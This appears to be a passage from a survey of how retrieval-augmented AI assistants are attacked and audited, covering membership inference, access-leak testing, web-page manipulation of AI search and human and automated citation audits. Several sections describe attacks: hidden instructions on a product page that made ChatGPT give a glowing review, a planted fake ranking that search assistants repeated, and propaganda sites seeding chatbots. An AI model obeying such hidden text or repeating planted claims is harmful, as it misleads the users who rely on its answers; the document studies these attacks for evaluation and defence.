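A system that refuses to copy its documents may still reveal which ones it has. Membership inference is the attempt to find this out. In older attacks, the attacker asked about a document more or less openly, for example by quoting part of it and asking whether it appeared in the context. A filter can be trained to spot such questions.

*Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has a copy of a document and uses questions that an ordinary user might ask to find out whether the system has it too. A language model writes about 30 questions that are hard to answer without the document, and the attacker compares the system's replies with the right answers. Many correct replies suggest that the document is in the corpus.

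Suppose all 30 questions have yes-or-no answers. A system that guessed would get about 15 right, and would get 22 or more less than 1% of the time, so 22 might serve as the threshold. But a language model often does better than guessing, because it has learned something about the subject in training. The attacker therefore needs to set the threshold using documents that are certainly absent from the corpus.

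Naseh and colleagues compared attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the attacker wrongly reports one in 100 absent documents as present. At that rate, their method identified about twice as many documents in the corpus as earlier attacks did, and it cost less than two cents per document. Simple detectors flagged questions from the earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as questions from the new method.

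The method could give a false positive if the corpus holds a near copy of the document or another text with the same facts. This could happen often with published articles, but it matters less for a patient's file, since few other documents would contain the same details. The attacker must also already know the document's contents, so the attack reveals only that a particular organisation holds it.

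### Testing access rights with marked documents

Neither of these tests checks whether each employee gets only what she is allowed to see. An operator can test this by creating documents, each with an invented detail that appears nowhere else, and asking about them from accounts of different rank. A plan for the handbook assistant might look like this.

| Test document | Clerk's account | Team manager's account | Personnel officer's account |
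|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday notice | May read | May read | May read |
| Team budget | May not read | May read | May not read |
| Salary review | May not read | May not read | May read |

If the salary review gives a fictional employee a raise of 7.31% and the clerk's answer contains that number, it almost certainly came from the review. The tester should ask directly, ask for summaries, and ask questions to which the forbidden document is merely relevant. The personnel officer's account has to get the right answers to the same questions. Otherwise, the clerk's failure to get them may only mean that the system never indexed the review.

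The tester should check the retrieval logs as well as the answers, because the retriever may pass the generator a salary review the user isn't allowed to see, even if the answer doesn't mention it. A differently worded question could then expose it. The tester should also withdraw an account's permission and repeat the question, because an index that copies permissions only once a night will keep serving the document until the next update.

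A test can find no leaks even when the system does leak, and the chance of this depends on the number of attempts. If the system leaked on 1% of such questions, the probability of finding no leak in 300 independent questions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 30 questions, it would be 74%.

This test would have missed both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because the employee was entitled to everything that Copilot retrieved for her. To find such flaws, a tester has to send hostile text from outside, through an email account or a support form, and check outgoing network traffic for the invented details, since the visible answer may look normal even as data leaks.

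### Steering AI search through public pages

Assistants that search the public web take in text from anyone with a website. Attackers who target these assistants usually want to change the answers, and journalists have shown that this can take little effort.

For the Guardian article *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*, Evershed (2024) built a fake product page for a camera, gave ChatGPT the page's address and asked whether the camera was worth buying. The response to an ordinary version of the page was positive but balanced. When the page included hidden instructions to review the camera favourably, the response was entirely positive, even if the page also contained bad reviews. Because Evershed supplied the address, the experiment tested only whether the page could influence ChatGPT once it had read the page, not whether ChatGPT would have found the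 page by itself.

In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes*, Germain (2026) tested both steps. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented championship as evidence. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking to people who asked, but Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as true.

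No other page on the web covered the subject, so the retriever had little else to return. RAG Security Bench also found that planted texts worked best when few correct ones competed with them. Germain's demonstration therefore applies to obscure subjects, such as a small firm with few reviews, but not to questions that many reliable pages answer.

### The Pravda network

The same issue is at the centre of a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect that its articles are meant for search engines and AI systems. They call this supposed strategy "LLM grooming".

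NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in an audit published in March 2025. It gave every chatbot 15 false claims that the network had spread, each in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 56 responses, or 12%.

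These figures show that the chatbots often repeated claims the network had promoted. They are weaker evidence that the network caused this, since the claims also circulated elsewhere and a chatbot can link to a page in order to reject it. The 33% also isn't the rate an ordinary user would see, because only a third of the prompts were neutral.

A later NewsGuard audit of false news claims in general found that chatbots repeated them in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of responses that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. Among responses that gave an answer, the rate rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so about half of the overall increase came from chatbots no longer declining to answer. NewsGuard links the change to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposes them to whatever the search returns.

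*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok about claims from the Pravda network. About 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. These references tended to appear where reliable outlets had published little on the exact claim. The researchers call this a data void and conclude that it explains the results better than successful grooming. They describe their study as small.

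The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, also points to data voids in *Talking Points* (2025). It put 300 questions in five languages to four chatbots and found that 18% of the responses cited Russian state-attributed sources. The share was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions written with malicious intent. This supports the suspicion that NewsGuard's choice of prompts raised its figure, although the institute counted citations rather than false statements.

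The audits used different claims, chatbots and dates, so both the 33% and the 5% could be accurate. The two explanations also overlap, because a propagandist can look for a subject that reliable outlets have ignored and publish their own material on it, as Germain did with hot dogs. The remaining dispute is whether millions of articles can change answers on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. Researchers could test this by selecting false claims that the network has repeated equally often, some with plenty of reliable coverage and some with almost none, and asking chatbots about both kinds in the same neutral words. If volume alone is enough, the chatbots should repeat the well-covered claims too. Running each question with web search on and off would help separate the effect of retrieved pages from what the models learned in training.

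## Human audits of answers against their sources

An assistant can misreport its documents even if nobody has attacked them. Researchers measure how often deployed products do this by asking them questions, saving the answers, and having people compare each answer with the pages it cites. This is slow, but it tests the product customers use, including its search engine and document store, which outsiders can't copy into a laboratory.

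### Counting support for each statement

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) introduced citation recall and citation precision, the two standard measures, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. They required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", but not for questions to the user or remarks about the system itself.

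A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose the handbook assistant gives an answer with three statements and four citations, A to D.

| Statement | Citation | What the cited page contains | Support | Counts towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may carry over up to five days and must use them by 31 March. | A | The five-day limit, but no deadline | Partial | Yes |
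| (same statement) | B | The deadline, but no limit | Partial | Yes |
| Managers must approve requests within a week. | C | Managers approve requests, with no time limit | Partial | No |
| Staff on parental leave may carry over all their unused days. | D | The same rule | Full | Yes |

The citations fully support the first and third statements, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Dropping citation C would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 67% because the claim about managers would be no better supported. Attaching dozens of pages to every sentence might raise recall, but precision would fall sharply, so an audit needs both measures.

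In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four products. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers hired 34 graders through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, after testing them on sample answers. The graders also rated, from one to five, how strongly they agreed that each answer was helpful.

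| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowered the average recall. The other three products averaged 65%. Recall also varied with the type of question. It averaged only 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions, perhaps because few web pages answer them directly and the products wrote unsupported text instead.

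The least precise product got the highest ratings for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and helpfulness. They suggest that a sentence copied from a cited page is easy to support but less likely to answer the question. However, the correlation is based on the averages of only four products, too few to establish a general rule.

Citation recall and precision measure faithfulness, not correctness, so a product that accurately repeated false web pages could score 100% on both.

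### Legal research tools

Lawyers need answers to be both true and properly sourced, since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial research tools with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't later choose the ones that produced the worst answers. The set had 80 general legal questions, including some from bar exams; 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law; 30 that asked for simple facts about cases; and 22 that contained a false assumption.

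The researchers graded the answers themselves, using their legal training. An answer was "accurate" if it was true and its key claims had valid citations. It was "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key claim. Refusals and true answers without citations counted as "incomplete". The last column below, calculated from the others, shows the hallucination rate excluding incomplete answers.

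| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column, but only as reliable as Westlaw in the fifth. It searches articles by its publisher's lawyers rather than the full body of case law, and it often failed to give a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

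Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, with an average of 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, answers of Westlaw's length would raise its rate from 21% to about

1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) = 0.31

or 31%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

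Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as being in force but cited a judgment that had struck it down. Westlaw presented a company's statement about its own policy as a court's ruling. Both links worked, so a reader would have had to open and understand the judgments to notice the mistakes.

General benchmarks for RAG systems often miss such errors because they treat every document in the corpus as true and applicable, as Magesh and colleagues note. In law, a genuine document can have no force, perhaps because a higher court has overruled it or it comes from the wrong state. The grading rules therefore count an answer that accurately reports an inapplicable case as hallucinated, although it would be faithful in the sense used here.

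The audit also found that Westlaw sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case, an error that a count of bad citations would miss. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases marked as bad law. This would make the remaining citations look better, but the claims most likely to be false would be harder to check.

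### The dispute with the vendors

The vendors and the researchers disagreed about what a hallucination is. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a new version after the test, it said that this promise applied to the linked citations and did not mean the tool was perfect. On this narrow definition, a citation is sound if its link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question would then never hallucinate.

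Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two tools, refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The first version of the study therefore included only the more limited of the two, Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access after those results came out, and the researchers added the Westlaw tool to the paper after testing it in May 2024. They also rechecked every answer they had labelled as hallucinated, which barely changed the results. For example, the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI rose from 19% to 20%.

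The new tool hallucinated about twice as often as the one already tested, so it didn't help the company's case. But the episode shows how much an audit of closed products depends on which ones vendors let researchers use.

### Finding the source of a quotation

In CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reports testing a narrower skill. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. An earlier CJR test used the same design on ChatGPT alone.

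The researchers checked whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and web address. They labelled an answer "correct" if all three were right, "correct but incomplete" if something was missing, and partially or completely incorrect if it contained errors. They used separate labels for answers that gave no information and for cases where the publisher had blocked the tool's crawler, the program that collects web pages.

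The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% incorrect, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Many of Grok 3's errors were wrong URLs. It gave 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes after identifying the right article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts but expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered.

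The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they declined less often. Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

These error rates don't measure how often AI search misreports the news, because the researchers didn't compare any summaries with the articles. They also used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, which guaranteed that Google would succeed. The results show that the AI tools often failed at a task a Google search could do, but they don't show how the two would compare on randomly chosen excerpts.

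### News answers in 18 countries

The largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters working in 14 languages each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as who the Pope was and how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs.

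In all, 271 journalists graded answers without being told which assistant had written them. There were 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added a slant not in the source. They rated problems with a material effect, such as factual errors that could mislead a reader, as "significant".

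Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The table gives the rates for each assistant. Its last column is calculated from the counts in the report's appendix and excludes errors in direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
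|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did far worse than the other three assistants overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but most of these problems concerned where the information came from. It had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. However, 20% of its answers with direct quotations had a significant problem with those quotations. Once quotations are included in the accuracy measure, Gemini loses its lead, and all four assistants have rates between 18% and 22%.

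The wording of the test may have caused some of those problems. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" but linked to another organisation or to nothing. The graders found incorrect or uncheckable attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. EBU suggests that Gemini may have named the broadcaster in response to the request without actually using its sources. Most users don't ask for a named broadcaster, so the 72% may overstate the problem in everyday use. Asking the same questions without the request would measure the difference.

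The journalists also noticed faults that a fixed scoring program would probably have missed. Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT below an answer on the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. One of the others was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the text.

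### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

The headline error rates are 17–33% for the legal tools, 45% for the news assistants and more than 60% for finding quotations. In the first audit, 48.5% of statements lacked full support. The audits counted different things, so these figures don't establish that the legal tools were the most reliable. The table shows how three of the audits would treat the same fault.

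| Fault | Search engines (2023) | Legal tools (2024) | News assistants (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true key statement has no citation | Lowers recall | Incomplete | Sourcing problem |
| A true key statement cites a page that doesn't support it | Lowers recall and precision | Hallucination | Sourcing problem |
| A false statement cites a page that supports it | None | Hallucination | Accuracy problem |

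In the news audit, for example, Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article supported this, so a check of support alone would probably have passed the statement, even though it was almost 20 years out of date.

The unit of counting matters as well. Liu and colleagues counted statements, while Magesh and colleagues and EBU counted whole answers. Suppose that one statement in ten is faulty and that faults occur independently. The error rate per statement is 10%, but the share of ten-statement answers with at least one fault is

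1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

or 65%. The same product could therefore look fairly reliable in one audit and very unreliable in another.

The audits also treat refusals differently. The EBU left them out of its percentages, while Magesh and colleagues counted them in the total as incomplete answers. When refusals count in the total, a tool can lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult questions, without improving any answer it gives.

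Comparisons between products are more reliable within one audit than across audits, because each audit used the same questions and rules for every product. None of these audits tested whether a cited page had influenced the answer.

### How far graders agree

A percentage based on human judgement is only as reliable as the judgement. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth grader relabel 48 answers using only their written rules. The new labels matched the originals in 85.4% of cases, or 41 of the 48. Because two graders would sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

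κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported value was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.365:

(0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77

This is good agreement for a difficult task, but with only 48 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

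Liu and colleagues had three people grade each of 250 answers. Pairs of graders agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement, and 94.6% of the time on whether a statement needed a citation. The second figure is high partly because nearly all statements needed one. Two graders who each answered "yes" at random 95% of the time would agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Whether a citation supports its statement is the harder and more important judgement, and pairs of graders disagreed on it almost one time in five, so the result could depend on who graded the citation.

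Neither CJR nor EBU reports how often its graders agreed. CJR's graders had less to interpret, since they could check a headline and a link directly. An agreement figure is more necessary for the EBU study, where hundreds of journalists had to decide whether a problem was significant. EBU gave them written rules, examples and briefings. Project teams then checked whether the evidence was clear for the problems rated as significant. That review could remove false alarms but was less likely to find errors that a journalist had overlooked.

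Differences in how strictly the broadcasters graded probably matter little when comparing the four assistants, because every broadcaster graded all of them, but they matter more when comparing countries. In the BBC's part of the study, 47% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 72% across all the broadcasters. Gemini may cite sources better in English, the BBC's journalists may have been more lenient, or the BBC's extra questions may have been easier. It would help separate these explanations if two broadcasters that work in the same language graded each other's answers.

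### Which questions the researchers asked

In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing ranged from 9% for the question about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for the question about whether Trump was starting a trade war. An audit of the same products could therefore produce a rate near either figure, depending on which kind of question it used more.

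Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They state that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers meet errors in daily work, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. EBU started from real searches and didn't select for difficulty, but it kept questions on which many of the broadcasters had published something. It also had to fix the list well in advance, which left out most breaking news. Both choices probably made the test easier than everyday use. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks on AI crawlers during the test, so the assistants could access pages they might not normally reach.

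Some products don't answer every question. EBU considered including Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, but Google often showed none for current news, including most of the 30 questions. Similarly, NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries in the 2023 audit because its answers appeared within a page of search results. An audit of such a product needs to report how often the product answers as well as how often its answers are wrong. A company could lower the error rate users experience by showing summaries only for easy questions, which would help users but not make the system better at reading sources.

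### How quickly the results age

Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change while they were testing it, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The Tow Center ran its queries in February 2025, and Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) presented the results on 5 March in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*. The EBU published the news audit on 21 October, more than four months after collecting the last answers. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in free ChatGPT. None of the four audits tested the 2026 version of any product.

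A repeated audit can show the direction of change if enough stays the same. In an earlier study, the BBC graded 362 answers that the same four assistants gave in December 2024, and 51% had a significant problem. In the new round, 37% of 237 answers did. With samples this large, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be.

The overall improvement may partly have causes other than better products. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which may have made the improvement look smaller. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving events, which would make the improvement look larger. To isolate the effect of product updates, the BBC would need to keep the same mix of questions and the same product tiers.

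DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the research, says in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. The obstacle is labour, since Liu and colleagues' graders needed about four minutes for each answer with citations. At that rate, grading 5,800 such answers would take almost 390 hours, and legal answers require experts. Automated checkers such as SourceCheckup avoid this work by using a language model as the grader.

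## Automated checks of answers against their sources

Most automated checkers, including SourceCheckup, which works on medical answers, follow the same procedure. The program splits an answer into claims, finds the passage that should support each one, and judges whether it does. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, turns these judgements into a score, which Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, give as

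faithfulness score = claims supported by the retrieved text / all claims in the answer

A program can do this for thousands of answers, but a mistake at any step changes the score.

### Scoring a five-claim answer

Suppose an employee who works 60% of full-time hours asks the handbook assistant about carrying over holiday. It replies: "Full-time staff can carry over up to five days, and you can carry over up to three. You must use them by 31 March. Your manager has to approve requests for more than two days. Requests close on 1 December."

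| Claim | What the handbook contains | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff can carry over up to five days. | The same limit | Yes |
| Staff on 60% hours can carry over up to three days. | The five-day limit in one passage, and in another a rule that reduces it in proportion to hours | Yes, by the two together |
| Staff must use the days by 31 March. | The same date | Yes |
| Managers must approve requests for more than two days. | The same rule | Yes |
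| Requests close on 1 December. | A closing date of 15 December | No |

The right score is 4/5, or 80%. The next table shows how the same answer would score if the checker made one mistake or split the text differently.

| What the checker does | Score |
|---|---|
| Splits and judges the answer as above | 4/5 = 80% |
| Divides the first claim into "full-time staff can carry over days" and "their limit is five" | 5/6 = 83% |
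| Joins the last two claims into one, which is then unsupported | 3/4 = 75% |
| Drops "for more than two days", so that the fourth claim seems to cover every request | 3/5 = 60% |
| Compares each claim with one passage at a time, so that neither passage supports the three-day limit | 3/5 = 60% |

If the checker dropped the qualifier and also read the passages separately, the score would fall to 40%. An answer with a single error can therefore score from 40% to 83%. Two scores are comparable only if the same software produced them.

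Checkers commonly compare a claim with one document at a time. *MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a small fact-checking model of the same name, counts a claim as supported if any single document supports it. The researchers could have joined the documents into one text, but none of their test data required it. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the model checks claims that depend on more than one document, such as the three-day limit.

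### Whether splitting helps

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can expose an error that is easy to miss in the whole. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a one-sentence summary of a television interview, which says that some airlines blame bad weather and labour disputes that they can't control, while experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims, two about what the airlines blame and two about what the experts dispute. In the interview, the expert accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one, so only the claim that experts dispute the weather excuse is unsupported. A judge that checks only the general meaning might pass the whole sentence.

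In tests, however, splitting each sentence into its two to four claims did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points. Other checkers gained up to 1.2 points or lost up to 3.3, and the best version of MiniCheck lost 1.4. Splitting also roughly doubled the cost of using GPT-4, though this may be worth paying because splitting shows readers which part of a sentence is wrong.

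Short claims can also lose their context. "You must use them by 31 March" has no clear meaning without the sentence before it. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to make sense alone, which changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. On average, the rewriting didn't improve any checker, perhaps because the passages usually made clear what the pronouns referred to.

Some scores measure only how similar an answer is to its source, not whether the source supports it. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) compared clauses from answers about programming with clauses from a textbook, and counted a clause as adherent if its similarity score exceeded 0.7. With a threshold well below two-thirds, any clause that shared a subject or an object with the textbook passed.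 At 0.9 or above, the method rejected many clauses that it should have accepted. At 0.7, the typical RAG system scored between 22% and 40%, depending on the language model. The textbook may still support some of the remaining clauses, since a sound inference may have no close match in the text. Similarity scores can also miss a contradiction, because "staff may carry over five days" and "staff may not carry over five days" differ by only one word.

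### Three kinds of judge

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. Researchers train it on pairs of texts labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A checker treats claims in the last two categories as unsupported. Many of the training pairs consist of two single sentences written for the purpose, which are much simpler to compare than a long document and a claim that depends on several parts of it.

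Small trained checkers use the same kind of model but add training data closer to the task. For MiniCheck's training data, GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts. GPT-4 then wrote two sentences for each fact, which supported it only when taken together, and worked all the sentences into a document. Removing one sentence usually left a document that no longer supported the claim. The researchers also cut real documents into parts, had GPT-4 summarise each part, and removed sentences to see which claims lost their support. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 entailment pairs. Other small checkers include Vectara's HHEM, which scores a text for consistency with its source, and LettuceDetect, which marks the unsupported words in an answer.

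A general language model can also check whether a passage supports a claim, without special training. RAGAS, for example, gives the model the claim, the passage and instructions. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, combines the judgments of several models so that the result doesn't depend on one model's biases.

*MiniCheck* compares the three kinds on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets. The measure is balanced accuracy:

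balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged)

A checker that passed every claim would score 50%, even if nearly all of them were supported. The cost below is for checking all 13,000 test claims once.

| Judge | Kind | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | Entailment model | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment model | 67.9% | $0.85 |
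| AlignScore | Small trained checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | Small trained checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Language model | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Language model | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4's average score at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The language models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Scores also varied widely between datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains questions written by specialists, every checker scored between 52% and 60%, hardly better than chance. On another dataset, both GPT-4 and MiniCheck exceeded 85%. An operator therefore can't assume that a checker's average score applies to their own documents.

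### What the benchmarks measure

RAGTruth, one of the most widely used test sets for checkers, contains 17,790 responses from six language models from 2023. Human annotators marked the words that contradicted the source or had no basis in it, and recorded whether each error was evident or subtle. In the question-answering part, they found at least one such error in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of those from the smallest Llama 2 model, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

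Because error rates differ between models, a checker can do well without comparing answers with their sources. If it learned to recognise Llama 2's style, it could flag those responses, pass GPT-4's, and be right more often than chance. Error rates also differ between RAGTruth's three tasks, and are highest when models write text from structured data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that such incidental features may correlate with the labels. Reporting results separately for each task and model would show whether a checker relies on these features.

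Artificial errors cause a bigger problem. Some benchmarks use faulty answers that a language model was told to make up, because this is cheaper than finding natural errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on each of several benchmarks and measured its F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the errors and most of its flags are right. The score was 99.6% on a benchmark of artificial errors, but only 66–69% on benchmarks of natural ones, including RAGTruth.

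The researchers' own benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains natural answers from three models, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters, compared with about 2,800 for the longest source for a question in RAGTruth. Up to six people labelled each answer, sentence by sentence. A language model with plain instructions did about as well on these benchmarks as specially trained detectors, contrary to earlier reports. About 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers contain an unsupported statement, but this isn't an estimate of how often models make such errors, because the researchers kept questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer.

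*FaithBench* (2024) shows how the choice of test items can make checkers look worse than they are. Checkers were right on only about 50% of its summaries, which ten language models wrote and people labelled. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithBench's designers chose articles on which existing checkers had often disagreed. If two checkers disagree on every item, one of them is right each time, so their average accuracy is 50% however good they are elsewhere. The same paper reports that newer judges did better, with balanced accuracy on FaithBench ranging from 60.8% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. These judges used a special prompting method, which may account for some of the improvement.

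Some of a checker's apparent errors are actually mistakes in the benchmark's labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search for such mistakes in fact-checking benchmarks. Three language-model judges examined each checker's written reasoning, one for completeness, one for logic and one for faithfulness. Human annotators then reviewed cases in which the reasoning had passed all three. They found wrong labels, and also claims on which reasonable people could differ. A checker's accuracy on these ambiguous claims is limited by how precisely "support" is defined. FaithBench has two extra labels for such claims, "questionable" and "benign".

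### Human and model judgements at TREC

The largest direct comparison of people with a language model comes from the 2024 RAG track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 sets of answers to 36 questions. Trained human judges and GPT-4o each read an answer sentence and the passage it cited, then rated the support as full, partial or none. For 22 of the questions, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's labels. The table gives the results for the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage from those questions.

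| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

The two labels matched in 56% of cases. Judges who chose at random with these frequencies would match in about 34%, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33

which is weak agreement. GPT-4o was also more generous. If partial support counts as half, the same sentences score 53% with the human judges and 64% with GPT-4o.

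On the other 14 questions, the people saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%. They may have noticed support they would otherwise have missed, or they may simply have accepted the label. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the two groups also judged different questions.

To check who was right when GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs. For pairs the original judges had labelled without help, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the original judge on 31%. The original judges had sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of an answer sentence, or gave partial credit to passages that were on topic but didn't support the answer. The result suggests that human labels aren't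 a perfect standard, but it depends on one person's judgement and covers only disputed pairs.

For ranking systems, the two kinds of judge agreed much better. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was above 0.79:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A correlation of 0.79 means that the two rankings order about 90% of system pairs the same way. A judge that overestimates support can still rank systems correctly if it does so equally for all of them. GPT-4o was therefore better suited to choosing between two systems than to certifying that one supports 95% of its sentences.

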